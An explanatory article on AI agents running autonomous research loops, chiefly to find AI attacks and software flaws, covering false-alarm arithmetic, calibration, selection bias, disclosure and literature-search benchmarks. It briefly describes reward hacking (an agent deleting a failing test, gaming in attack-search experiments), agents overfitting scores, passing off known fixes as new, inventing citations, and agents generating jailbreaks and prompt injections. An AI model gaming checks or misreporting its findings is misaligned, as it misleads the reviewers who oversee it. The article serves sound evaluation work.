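# Autoresearch by AI agents: finding new threats from the research literature and judging what they find

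## What autoresearch is and what it produces

Autoresearch is a way of doing research in which an AI agent proposes an idea, tests it, reads the result and tries again, without a person deciding each step. An AI agent is a language model that can search the web, edit files and run programs, and that uses the results to choose its next step. The harness is the program around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and checks. The best-known loop of this kind is designed to train better language models, but the method has other uses. Security researchers now run agents that look for new ways to make AI models misbehave and for exploitable mistakes in ordinary software.

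Autoresearch produces a stream of claims, often more than a person can check by hand. Each claim is only a candidate finding until somebody has checked it, because some are true and new but others are errors, or old results that the agent did not recognise as old.

The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) uses the word "autoresearch" more broadly, for the whole range of AI involvement in science. Its scale runs from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where AI carries out research from start to finish without routine human help. It places even the most ambitious current systems at L2, where the AI does the work and people decide whether the result is valid. This is conservative but sensible, because a system's ability to get from an idea to a finished paper in one run is not a reason to trust the paper.

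### The loop, step by step

Most versions go through the same steps. The agent reads papers, existing code, and the log of its own previous attempts. It proposes a change that might help and writes the code for it. A test runs the code and returns a result, usually a number. The agent compares that number with the best so far, keeps the change or throws it away, writes down what happened, and goes back to reading.

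Small design choices determine whether anyone can make sense of the results. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) is a case study of an agent that tries out new model designs, testing exactly one hypothesis at a time. This is slow, but it means each result can be traced to one idea. Every attempt goes into a log with a fixed template that records why the agent tried it, which literature it drew on, what it changed, how much computing it used and what the result was. The log serves as the agent's memory between sessions, and it may be a human reviewer's only account of how a finding came about.

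Research takes more than repeated attempts. *EvoMaster* (2026), which describes a framework for scientific agents, sets four conditions for a real loop: (1) the feedback must come from outside the model's own reflection; (2) the record must outlast the run that produced it; (3) the record must change some later choice; and (4) any decision to promote an idea, roll it back or stop must rest on explicit evidence. An agent that declares a piece of code unsafe, then rereads its own verdict and repeats it, fails the first condition, however many rounds it completes.

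### From literature agents to Karpathy's loop

The reading half of the loop matured first. A literature agent searches for papers and web pages, reads them and writes a summary with citations. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early one called PaperQA2. It turns a question into a keyword search, cuts the papers it finds into passages, and ranks the passages. A language model then summarises each promising passage and scores its relevance. The agent can also follow citations from one paper to the next, and search again if the first results seem insufficient. Accuracy fell when the researchers made the agent follow a fixed sequence of steps instead of choosing its own.

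Companies soon offered similar agents to the public under the name "deep research". Google did so in 2024, and OpenAI and Perplexity in 2025, according to the dates in the references of *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025). *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) breaks their work into five actions (plan, search, read, analyse, synthesise), which the agent can take in any order while it updates a running store of plans and evidence. These agents read and write, but they usually don't run experiments to check what they read.

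Other systems did run experiments. The AI Scientist (2024) went from an idea to code, results, a written paper and an automated review, at a cost of about $15 a paper according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026).

The name "autoresearch" caught on in March 2026 with a much smaller project by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees and later the head of AI at Tesla. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, gave a coding agent a working setup for training a small language model on a single graphics processor and let it experiment overnight. The agent may change anything in the file that contains the model and its training procedure, but it may not change the file that prepares the data and computes the score. A human writes the agent's instructions in a third, plain-text file. Every training run lasts five minutes, so models of different sizes and designs are compared on equal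 terms, and the agent gets through about twelve experiments an hour. The score is "validation bits per byte", roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. The agent keeps a change if it lowers the score and otherwise discards it.

Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, according to *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) in Fortune. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, the 20 changes sped up its training by 11%. About 97% of the experiments led nowhere, but this hardly mattered because each failure took five minutes of machine time and no human attention. The gain on the larger model is better evidence that the changes work than the count of 20. After 700 tries against the same score, a few changes may look good by luck, but luck is a less likely explanation when the improvement carries over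 to a different model.

The project automates only part of the research process. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a full research loop as ideation, experiments, paper writing and review, and notes that Karpathy's version covers only the coding and the experiments. A person had already chosen the question and the score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the pattern's success to that score, a single number that either went down or did not. In The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, Karpathy describes results as worse in anything "softer", where no such number exists. The score also doesn't show which directions an agent should give up. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) observes that, without outside direction, such loops tend to settle into small refinements of whatever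 currently works best.

A clear score can also lead an agent to cheat by raising its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking. For instance, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the test that fails.

Parts of security research suit this kind of loop well because a program can detect a crash or count how often an attack works. It is much harder to write a program that decides whether the crash matters or whether the attack is new.

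### Three kinds of claim, and what would make each one true

The first product is a claim about the literature, such as "three papers report that this defence fails on long inputs". It holds if the papers exist, each of them supports the statement, and the agent has not left out others that contradict it. Skarlinski and colleagues had experts sort statements into those with a supporting citation, those with no citation, and those whose citation did not support them. A reviewer should separate the true statements in the last group from the false ones, because a true statement needs only a better reference, while a false one should be removed. Negative claims are the hardest to check because no citation can establish that nobody has tried an idea, so their reliability depends on how thorough the search was.

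Agents also produce new attacks on AI models, such as jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material such as a web page so that the model follows them instead of its user's. One striking transcript is weak evidence that an attack works, because a model's output varies from one run to the next. Convincing evidence requires someone else to reproduce the attack on requests that weren't used to develop it, with a stated rule for what counts as success. Showing that the attack is better than earlier ones also requires running the earlier ones on the same model with the same computing budget.

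When an agent reports a flaw in ordinary software, it claims that a particular version of a program contains a mistake an attacker could use. The natural evidence is a proof of concept, a small working demonstration that triggers the flaw. A program can then automatically check that the demonstration does what the agent claims. A crash proves that a bug exists, but not that an outsider can reach the faulty code in a normal installation or would gain anything by doing so. Judging those two points usually takes someone who knows the software.

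### Three senses of "new"

A true result is a discovery only if it is also new. In the weakest sense, a result is new to the agent, meaning that the idea didn't appear in its log or in anything it read during the run. This is easy to check but is weak evidence of a discovery, because the model may have learned the idea in training and reproduced it without any sign of where it came from.

In the second sense, a result is new relative to the methods and papers the agent was given. A reviewer can test this by comparing the result with a known collection, but has to decide what to compare, such as performance or the underlying ideas. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that started from 33 published attack methods produced stronger ones, mostly by recombining parts of the originals, and the researchers saw no fundamental algorithmic novelty.

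The strongest sense of "new" is new to the world, and nobody can prove that a finding meets it. A thorough search that finds no earlier version makes the claim more plausible, but a single overlooked paper refutes it. Software flaws are harder to check because finders and maintainers usually keep a flaw secret until a fix exists, so a search of public records can miss a flaw that several people already know about. If an agent presents a finding as new when it was already known or published, the finding is a rediscovery.

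Autoresearch itself drew this charge from some critics, who told Karpathy that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, a family of methods that Google, Microsoft and others had used for years to automate the search for better model designs. Karpathy answered that the older methods he had in mind were far weaker, because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet. Both sides have a point, since the optimisation loop was old but had not included an agent that could read a paper and form a hypothesis about what to try next.

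Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they inspected agent-written papers by hand. They checked whether the reported numbers matched the output files and whether the references existed, but left novelty to separate review scores because they considered it inherently subjective. That describes research ideas well, but it may be a little too strong for software flaws, where an earlier bug report can settle whether a flaw is new.

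### The measures in plain words

Suppose a program contains ten real flaws, and an agent reports eight flaws, of which six are real. Its precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, is six out of eight, or 75%. Its recall, the share of real flaws that it found, is six out of ten, or 60%. Low precision wastes the time of people who read the reports, while low recall leaves flaws in place that someone else may find. Nobody knows the total number of flaws in ordinary software, so researchers measure recall on tests with known answers.

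The definitions of precision and recall vary between sources. Companies often call precision the "true-positive rate". Anthropic (2026) reports this rate on a public dashboard of flaws that its Claude models found in open-source software. It computes the rate only over findings that outside security firms have reviewed, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix as true positives. A high rate there means that the flaws are real, but not necessarily that they were new or worth repairing. Skarlinski and colleagues tested their agent on multiple-choice questions and calculated precision over only the questions it chose to answer. If an agent answers five questions out of ten and gets four right, its precision is 80%, although it answered only 40% of all ten correctly. In the same test, recall means the share of questions for which the agent cited the right paper.

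Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches the share of its claims that prove correct. If an agent marks ten findings "90% sure", about nine should be real. Eight could be due to chance in such a small sample, but five would mean that the agent is overconfident. An agent can be wrong often and still be well calibrated if it gives its weak findings low confidence.

A held-out test uses cases that the agent could not see while it was developing its method. Suppose an agent refines an attack on one forbidden request until it works every time. Researchers then try the attack on twenty requests that the agent has never seen. It works on six, and six out of twenty is the result they should report. Skarlinski and colleagues checked PaperQA2 in a similar way. They wrote 101 new questions after most of the engineering was done and found no significant drop in accuracy. A held-out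 test loses its value if it is contaminated, meaning that its answers are in the model's training data or in material that the agent can read during the test.

The same six out of twenty gives an attack success rate of 30%. This rate is the share of attempts in which an attack makes an AI system do what the attacker wanted, as decided by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, another model or a simple rule, and the choice can change the rate a lot. A rule that counts every reply without an apology as a success might count twelve of the same twenty replies, or 60%, because it also counts polite, useless answers.

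### How a software flaw gets reported

A report of a software flaw should reach someone who can fix it before it reaches someone who would exploit it. A maintainer is the person responsible for a software project, who receives these reports and fixes the flaws. Maintainers of open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, are often volunteers.

The work begins with triage, which means sorting reports into real, false, duplicate and unimportant ones. The finder then privately tells the maintainer what the flaw is, which version it affects and how to reproduce it. The maintainer confirms the problem and prepares a fix, or patch. Both sides keep the details private until the patch is released or an agreed deadline passes, commonly 90 days. This period is called the embargo, and security researchers call the whole process coordinated disclosure. The embargo protects users who don't have a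 fix yet, and the deadline gives the maintainer a reason to act on the report.

Along the way the flaw may get a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. CVE-2014-0160, for example, is Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. GitHub, the code-hosting site, issues its own identifiers, which begin with GHSA. These identifiers let everyone refer to the same flaw, but they don't measure how serious it is, and many real flaws never receive one.

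Anthropic follows this procedure for the flaws that Claude finds, and outside security firms help triage them and notify maintainers. Anthropic also publishes a hash of each report so that it can later prove it had the report by that date. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the full text with a standard formula, and it reveals nothing about the contents. Once the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the text, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint to check that the report hasn't changed since the hash was published.

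The dashboard can also show up to three severity ratings per flaw, each on a scale from low to critical. Claude gives one when it first analyses the finding, a security firm gives another if it reviews the case, and the maintainer may give a third, typically in a published advisory. All three can be compared only for findings that both the firm and the maintainer have rated.

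## The arithmetic of false alarms, confidence and review time

The value of a stream of candidate findings depends on how many are real and how much work it takes to tell which ones. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of both.

### Why a careful agent can be mostly wrong

Suppose an agent examines 10,000 functions, the small named units that make up a program, and 20 of them contain a flaw. The agent's recall is 80%, so it reports 16 of the 20. Its false-alarm rate is 1%, so it wrongly reports one in 100 sound functions. Because 9,980 functions are sound, even this low rate produces about 100 false reports alongside the 16 real ones. The agent's precision, the share of its reports that are real, is therefore 16 out of about 116, or just under 14%.

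The same steps work for any numbers. Let p be the base rate (the share of functions that contain a flaw), r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. Out of N functions, the agent correctly reports N × p × r and wrongly reports N × (1 − p) × f. Dividing the real reports by all reports cancels N and leaves:

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

When flaws are rare, the false-alarm rate affects precision far more than recall does. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision from 14% to only 17%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 24%.

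Security researchers met this problem long before AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a program that checks a million computer log records a day for break-ins, of which 20 come from attacks. Even if the program caught every attack, it could raise a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson also thought that staff would soon ignore a system whose alarms were wrong half the time, though his evidence came from power stations and factories because nobody had run the experiment in computer security.

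Precision depends on the base rate, so a precision figure from one body of code doesn't carry over to another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) makes this point about detectors in general. If the same agent moves to a well-audited program with only 2 flawed functions in 10,000, its precision falls below 2%, even though the agent is as good as before.

The base rate also falls as the agent succeeds. *NOVA*, a mathematical model of AI discovery (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), calls the result a "contamination trap". Once the easy discoveries are gone, a false-alarm rate that used to be tolerable lets in more errors than discoveries. In the example, half the reports are real if the false-alarm rate is 0.16%. When only 2 flaws are left to find, the rate has to be 0.016% for half the reports to be real. New discoveries also get more expensive. If some discoveries are much easier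 to stumble on than others, and the differences follow the pattern the model assumes, the total cost of D distinct discoveries grows as D to some power above 1. If that power is 2, twice as many discoveries cost four times as much.

*RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark for programs that scan code for flaws, gives recall much more weight than precision because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. It rates a tool with 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate above one with 25% recall and a 5% rate. But if 30% is the share of sound functions that the tool flags, the first tool would produce almost 3,000 false reports in the example, along with 18 real ones. At four hours a report, reviewing them would take about 12,000 hours, and the high recall protects users only if someone reviews them all.

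### What a second check is worth

The usual remedy is to have another agent or program try to confirm each report before a person sees it. Suppose this validation step keeps 90% of the real reports and rejects 95% of the false ones.

| | Agent alone | With validation |
|---|---|---|
| Real reports | 16 | 14.4 |
| False reports | 99.8 | 5.0 |
| Precision | 14% | 74% |
| Share of all flaws reported | 80% | 72% |
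| Review time at four hours a report | 463 hours | 78 hours |

Validation saves about 385 hours and loses an average of 1.6 real flaws. Most teams would accept that, unless one of the lost flaws turned out to be critical.

The calculation is simpler in odds, as *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) pointed out for medical studies. A random function in the example has odds of 1 to 499 of being flawed. A report from the agent multiplies those odds by 80, the recall divided by the false-alarm rate, which raises them to about 1 to 6. Validation multiplies them by 90/5, or 18, which raises them to nearly 3 to 1. Each further check multiplies the odds again.

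Pauker was responding to *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005), which had applied the same reasoning to science. It argued that a field that tests many unlikely hypotheses with small studies and flexible methods will publish mostly false findings. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) replied that a finding is much more likely to be true once other studies have replicated it. It also cited a survey of reported links between genes and diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

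The multiplication works only if the checks make different mistakes. If half of the agent's false reports come from a misunderstanding that the validator shares, and it approves that half, precision reaches only 22%, not 74%. This is a danger when the same model does both jobs. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating agents, warns that a checker that sees the first agent's whole chain of work tends to adopt its assumptions. In that system, the checker receives one specific claim with its evidence and tries to refute it. A quoted rejection rate of 95% should come from tests on the agent's own false reports, because ordinary sound code is easier to recognize as sound.

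Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, objected that Ioannidis had partly assumed his conclusion, because his model let even the best studies provide only modest evidence. The same caution applies to software flaws, because a crash that anyone can replay may raise the odds that a flaw is real by far more than a factor of 18, which can overcome a very low base rate. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) examines the model's assumption that every hypothesis is either true or false. Some software flaws matter only in an unusual configuration, and counting them as real can change an agent's precision even when the agent stays the same.

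### Measuring stated confidence

If an agent attaches a confidence to each report, a reviewer can start with the most promising ones, provided that the numbers mean something. The commonest test is the expected calibration error. It sorts claims into groups, or bins, by stated confidence. For each bin it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of claims that proved real, and then it averages the gaps, giving bins with more claims more weight. Here is an agent that made 20 claims:

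| Stated confidence | Claims | Real | Share real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 10 points |
| 20% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is (10 × 20 + 6 × 10 + 4 × 5) / 20, or 14 points, compared with zero for perfect calibration.

The Brier score works claim by claim. It takes the difference between the stated confidence, written as a fraction, and the outcome (1 for real, 0 for false), squares it, and averages the squares. A claim made at 90% adds 0.01 if it proves real and 0.81 if it proves false. The agent above scores 0.241, and lower is better. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the standard way to split this score into three parts:

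Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate term

Resolution measures how well the confidence levels separate real claims from false ones. This agent's Brier score is 0.0235 − 0.03 + 0.2475 = 0.241. An agent that assigns 55% confidence to every claim, matching the overall share of real claims here, has an expected calibration error of zero but doesn't help a reviewer decide what to read first. Its Brier score is 0.2475, barely worse than the first agent's, so the first agent's varied, confident-looking numbers contain little information about which claims are real.

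Both measures need a lot of claims. If a perfectly calibrated agent makes ten claims at 90% confidence, its accuracy will differ from 90% by an average of seven points through chance alone. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the calibration error can change with the number of bins the evaluator chooses, and that a single wildly wrong prediction may hardly affect it. This is a weakness in security, where that prediction may be the important one.

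An agent calibrated at one base rate will also be miscalibrated at another. Suppose an agent is calibrated on a benchmark where half of the functions are flawed. When it is 90% sure that a function is flawed, its evidence is strong enough to multiply even odds by nine. In the 10,000-function program, where the odds start at 1 to 499, the same evidence justifies less than 2% confidence.

### Why the best of many tries looks too good

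An autoresearch loop keeps whatever scores highest, and part of a high score is luck. Suppose 100 attack methods all have a true success rate of 30%, and researchers test each one on its own random set of 50 requests. The measured rates will have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. The best of the 100 will score, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so it will appear to succeed about 46% of the time. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Testing the winner on held-out requests corrects the error, because its earlier luck doesn't carry over and its expected score is 30% again.

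In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 tasks from its results on only 32 of them. The agent could see its prediction error on six models, while the researchers kept a seventh hidden. Over 34 attempts, the error on the six visible models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but on the hidden model it rose from 3.90 to 4.00. None of the improvement carried over to the hidden model, and nobody could have seen this from the agent's own log.

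The effect isn't always so large. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) rechecked results from their own program for choosing machine-learning models, which had picked its winners on the test data and run well past its time limit. When they fixed both problems, the share of datasets on which it beat its competitors fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Picking on the test data explained only 4.8 points of that fall, and unequal computing time explained most of the rest. The selection bias in accuracy was at most 0.27 points, about a fifth of what a standard formula predicts. All the candidates faced the same test cases, so an easy batch raised every score together instead of favouring one candidate, and the formula ignores this.

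The size of the bias depends on how large the luck is compared with the real differences. *Valuing Winners* (2026) reports that the bias is greatest with small samples and near-ties, and that it fades when one option is clearly better. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, where the differences between repeated attempts by coding agents were about twenty times as large as the noise in the test, so choosing the best attempt was a good idea.

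A held-out test becomes less reliable as the agent keeps consulting it, because each answer reveals a little about the hidden cases. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes putting a program between the researcher and the hidden data to limit what each query can reveal. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tried an extreme version with AI research agents, which learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. These agents did as well as agents that saw the full score. With 5,000 test cases, 50 queries and at most seven improvements, their analysis guarantees with 95% confidence that the measured result is within about five points of the true value.

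Bertran and his co-authors also found little overfitting in ordinary use. It appeared when they gave agents access to the validation data, the cases used for scoring, and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10% better on the validation data than on held-out cases. To detect this, they had a fresh agent rebuild each model from a very short description of the method. Gains that depended on quirks of the validation data disappeared in the rebuilt models, and genuine gains remained.

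None of this helps if the score measures the wrong thing. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes "inversions", in which an average rises because a change helps many easy cases but ruins the hard ones that matter. A held-out average can have the same fault. Reward hacking, which also occurred in the Claudini experiments on new attacks, is another reason to check what the agent did as well as its score.

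### Checking a sample

A team with 2,000 findings can estimate its precision by checking a random sample of 200. If 180 prove real, the estimate is 90%. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 4 points, so the true figure probably lies between 86% and 94%. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

The formula assumes that the team draws each finding separately. Suppose it instead picks 20 files at random and checks all ten findings in each. If the findings in each file are either all right or all wrong, perhaps because the agent misread one shared piece of code, the 200 checks provide only about as much information as 20 separate ones, and the margin grows to 13 points. The margin also doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes. The team can't estimate recall from the sample, because it contains nothing that the agent missed.

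Teams naturally check the most severe findings first, which is sensible for protecting users but gives a poor estimate of overall precision. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 findings are labeled "critical" and 90% of those are real, while only half of the other 1,800 are. A team that checks only the critical ones will report 90% precision, when the true figure is 54%. The estimate can also be too low, because an agent that misunderstands a program may report a severe flaw that the program's design rules out. To correct for this, a team can check every critical finding and a random sample of the rest, then weight the two results by the size of each group. The true-positive rate on Anthropic's dashboard likewise describes the unreviewed findings only if the reviewed ones are typical.

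### When findings arrive faster than people can read them

Suppose the agent scans another 10,000 functions every week, and two reviewers have 80 hours a week between them. Without validation, each week brings 463 hours of review work, so the backlog grows by 383 hours. After ten weeks, the backlog is almost a year of work for both reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves in general that if the average load exceeds the cap on review time, the backlog grows without limit. If submissions keep growing and the cap doesn't, the share that reviewers can accept must fall towards zero.

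With validation, the load is 78 hours a week, just under the capacity of 80, but reports would still wait a long time. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a classic result from queueing theory in which the average wait is proportional to ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the load divided by the capacity. Here this factor is 39, and a third reviewer would bring it below 2. Reports arrive irregularly and some take much longer to review than others, so a team with almost no slack is slow to catch up after a bad week. The formula assumes that reports arrive one at a time at random moments, so an agent that delivers a hundred at once would cause longer waits.

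In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers also check less when they are busy. Because each hour spent on one report delays all the others, it is rational for them to accept more reports unread, and some of the errors they miss create extra work later. The precision of accepted findings may therefore fall as more reports arrive.

The fixed four hours per report is perhaps the least realistic number in the example. If a reviewer could dismiss a false report in half an hour, the original 116 reports would take about 114 hours instead of 463. Experienced maintainers used to spot false reports partly by judging the writing, since a careful report usually reflected careful work. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) argues that language models have weakened that signal because anyone can now produce a report in the proper form. Reproducers, the code or steps meant to trigger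 a reported bug, are no guarantee either. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of those generated by AI, compared with 5.1% of others, according to *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026). Some organisations, including Google and the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, have suspended certain submission channels under the pressure of reviewing reports.

### Cheap and expensive claims

All of these problems get worse as producing a claim becomes easier relative to checking it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of each separately. Computing power lowers the cost of producing claims, while scarce experts and slow feedback keep the cost of checking them high. The paper predicts that people will increasingly skip the check rather than wait for it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (Ma, 2026) argues that the effort of writing a scientific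 paper used to act as a rough filter. AI has removed much of that effort without making papers much easier to verify.

The gap varies widely between claims. A program can replay a crash in seconds, and a proof checker can confirm a formal proof mechanically. Testing an attack's success rate takes more computing and a trustworthy judge, but the work has a clear end.

"Nobody has done this before" is at the far end, because the search for an earlier version has no natural stopping point. Ma considers validity more laborious to check than novelty, since a reviewer can often form a first impression of novelty from the abstract. This seems right for first impressions of papers, but for software flaws novelty is often harder to check, because the crash is easy to confirm and many real fixes never appear in a public report. As *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* points out,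 an agent could present such a fix as a new discovery and no public record would contradict it.

The odds calculation shows how much a failed search should raise confidence that an idea is new. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the idea has already been published, and that a search would find the earlier version 80% of the time if it existed. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the idea is new rises from 50% to 83%. But if nine out of ten such ideas have already been published, which is plausible for an agent trained on much of the literature, the same result raises the chance only from 10% to 36%. A second search helps less than the formula suggests if it uses the same keywords and databases. These results depend on the 80% figure, the recall of the search, which a reviewer can't measure on the open literature because nobody knows how many relevant papers exist.

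## How well agents search and summarise research when the answer is known

When the answer is known, a grader can compare an agent's output with a paper, number or reference that somebody has already checked. The grader can also test each step separately, and agents are far more reliable at some steps than at others.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a researcher asks whether long inputs weaken a particular jailbreak defence. A typical literature agent splits this into smaller questions: which papers describe the defence, which test it, and whether any of those tests used long inputs. It searches for papers on each question, ranks the results and looks for relevant passages in the promising ones. It extracts claims from these passages, such as "the attack success rate rose from 10% to 40%", along with the conditions under which they hold. It then writes an answer with a source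 for each claim and, if asked, a confidence estimate.

Unless an agent searches again, each step has only what the previous one passed on. PaperQA2, the 2024 agent described earlier, used about 14.5 papers per question and cost $1 to $3 per question. In its most accurate runs it averaged only 1.26 searches per question, so it usually relied on the results of its first search.

Skarlinski and colleagues tested it on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about biology. Experts wrote the questions about obscure findings in recent papers, choosing answers that appeared in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else. The human competitors had a PhD in a relevant field or were working towards one. They had about a week and full use of the internet, and were paid for good results.

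| | PaperQA2 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 66.0% | 67.7% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 85.2% | 73.8% |

The researchers called the agent's precision superhuman, and the second row supports them. The agent got about as many questions right as the experts did, so its higher precision came from declining to answer more often. It declined 21.9% of the questions, while the experts' figures imply that they declined only about 8%, and it gave roughly half as many wrong answers. That is useful in a research assistant, although declining can also hide a failed search.

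Multiple-choice questions are easier than real research because the right answer is already on the page. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) replaced the multiple-choice LitQA2 with LitQA3, which has 168 questions that the agent must answer in its own words. Across all the kinds of biology task they compared, accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on their older benchmark. They also tested questions about figures and tables. Leading models did well when given the image, worse when given the whole paper and left to find the figure or table, and worst when they had to find the paper too.

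### Finding the right papers

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, recorded where searches go wrong on 540 questions from AutoResearchBench, each describing a single paper for the agent to identify. In one condition, they told the agent to search with the whole question, word for word. In another, it wrote short keyword queries and could revise them. The model was listed as GPT-5.6 Luna in both.

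| Outcome | Whole question | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96 | 133 |
| Wrong, after trying to read the target paper | 44 | 66 |
| Wrong, with the target in the search results but never opened | 67 | 277 |
| Wrong, with the target never in the results | 333 | 64 |

With keyword queries, the target paper appeared in the results for 88% of the questions, up from 38%, but accuracy rose only from 17.8% to 24.6%. The agent usually had the right paper in its results but ignored it. Even when the paper was among the first five results, the agent never opened it in 47% of cases.

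Making the agent read more did not improve its accuracy in Li and Zhao's test, even though the published counts imply that it was right 65% of the time when it had opened the target paper and 2% of the time when it hadn't. They made the agent look inside a paper after each search before it could search again or answer. It made 27.4% more reading attempts, but it tried to read the target on only 199 questions, compared with 191 before. Accuracy stayed at 24.6%, because the agent answered 60 more questions correctly but missed 60 that it had previously got right. Most of the extra reading went to the wrong papers, so the difficulty seems to be recognising which paper is worth opening. Limited computing may also have played a part, because 167 of the 277 runs in which the agent ignored the target ended at a limit on text or turns. Li and Zhao had also made the search collection unusually helpful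 by including the full text of the target papers.

Finding a whole body of work is harder than finding one paper. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven deep research agents found 20.92% of the papers experts had cited on a topic. Three newer agents reached at most 25.14%, mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), which covers papers that inspired later research, an ordinary search program placed 70% of these papers in its top 100 results, and agents recovered almost none of the other 30%. The agents also dropped many of the papers they did find, though they could usually explain why such a paper mattered once they had it.

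These low figures somewhat understate how well agents search. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) argues that a human reference list is a poor answer key because authors also cite papers for reasons mostly unrelated to the topic, such as crediting software, and an agent hasn't failed if it omits those. The paper also reports that an agent that read a paper's full text and repeatedly followed its references found about ten times as much of the cited literature as simple keyword searches did. That is a good reason to let agents follow citations, even if nobody knows exactly what share of the relevant work they find.

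### Reading them correctly

Agents do much better when they are given the papers. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) tested seven models on 18 papers about how calcium binds to a heart protein, using detailed instructions written by an expert. GPT-5.5 extracted 95.7% of the required information correctly. For the binding measurements alone, the top three models averaged 97.1% and the other four 93.0%. But the seven models correctly identified which form of the protein had been measured in only 80.7% of cases. A comparable mistake in security would be to copy an attack's success rate correctly but attribute it to the wrong version of the model.

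Repeating the task exposes some of the errors. Over five runs, the seven models got 76.4% of the items right every time, 4.4% wrong every time, and 19.2% right in some runs and wrong in others. One model, Kimi K2.6, scored 95.2% in its best run and about 80% or less in the other four, so the best run alone would have overstated its accuracy. Taking the answer that appeared in most of the five runs gave it a score of 89.0%. Cases where nearly all the models disagreed with the human reference data also revealed several errors in that data, including a wrong conversion factor.

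When Romanov and colleagues asked agents to find the papers themselves, the agents missed references or invented them. The researchers also cite Clark and colleagues (2025), who found that search workflows built on language models missed 68% to 96% of relevant studies but extracted 4% to 31% of items incorrectly. For threat research, this suggests that an agent's summary of a paper is usually more trustworthy than its choice of papers.

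### Invented references and unsupported sentences

Citations to sources that don't exist are much easier to detect than citations to real sources that don't support the sentence. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the links in answers from ten models and agents. It counted a link as invented if the link didn't open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it. By this rule, each system invented between 3% and 13% of its links.

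Google's deep research agent invented 13.3% of its links. OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight models that used ordinary search. Together the two agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models, but almost three-quarters of the agents' links came from Google's. The higher combined rate therefore shows a problem with one product more than with deep research in general. Some of the links counted as invented may have led to real pages that the archive never copied. All ten systems are now more than a year old.

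Most dead links are easy to remove. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program that tests links and let three newer models use it to correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a website blocked automated visitors or charged for access. In an earlier trial, the smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, for up to 14 rounds.

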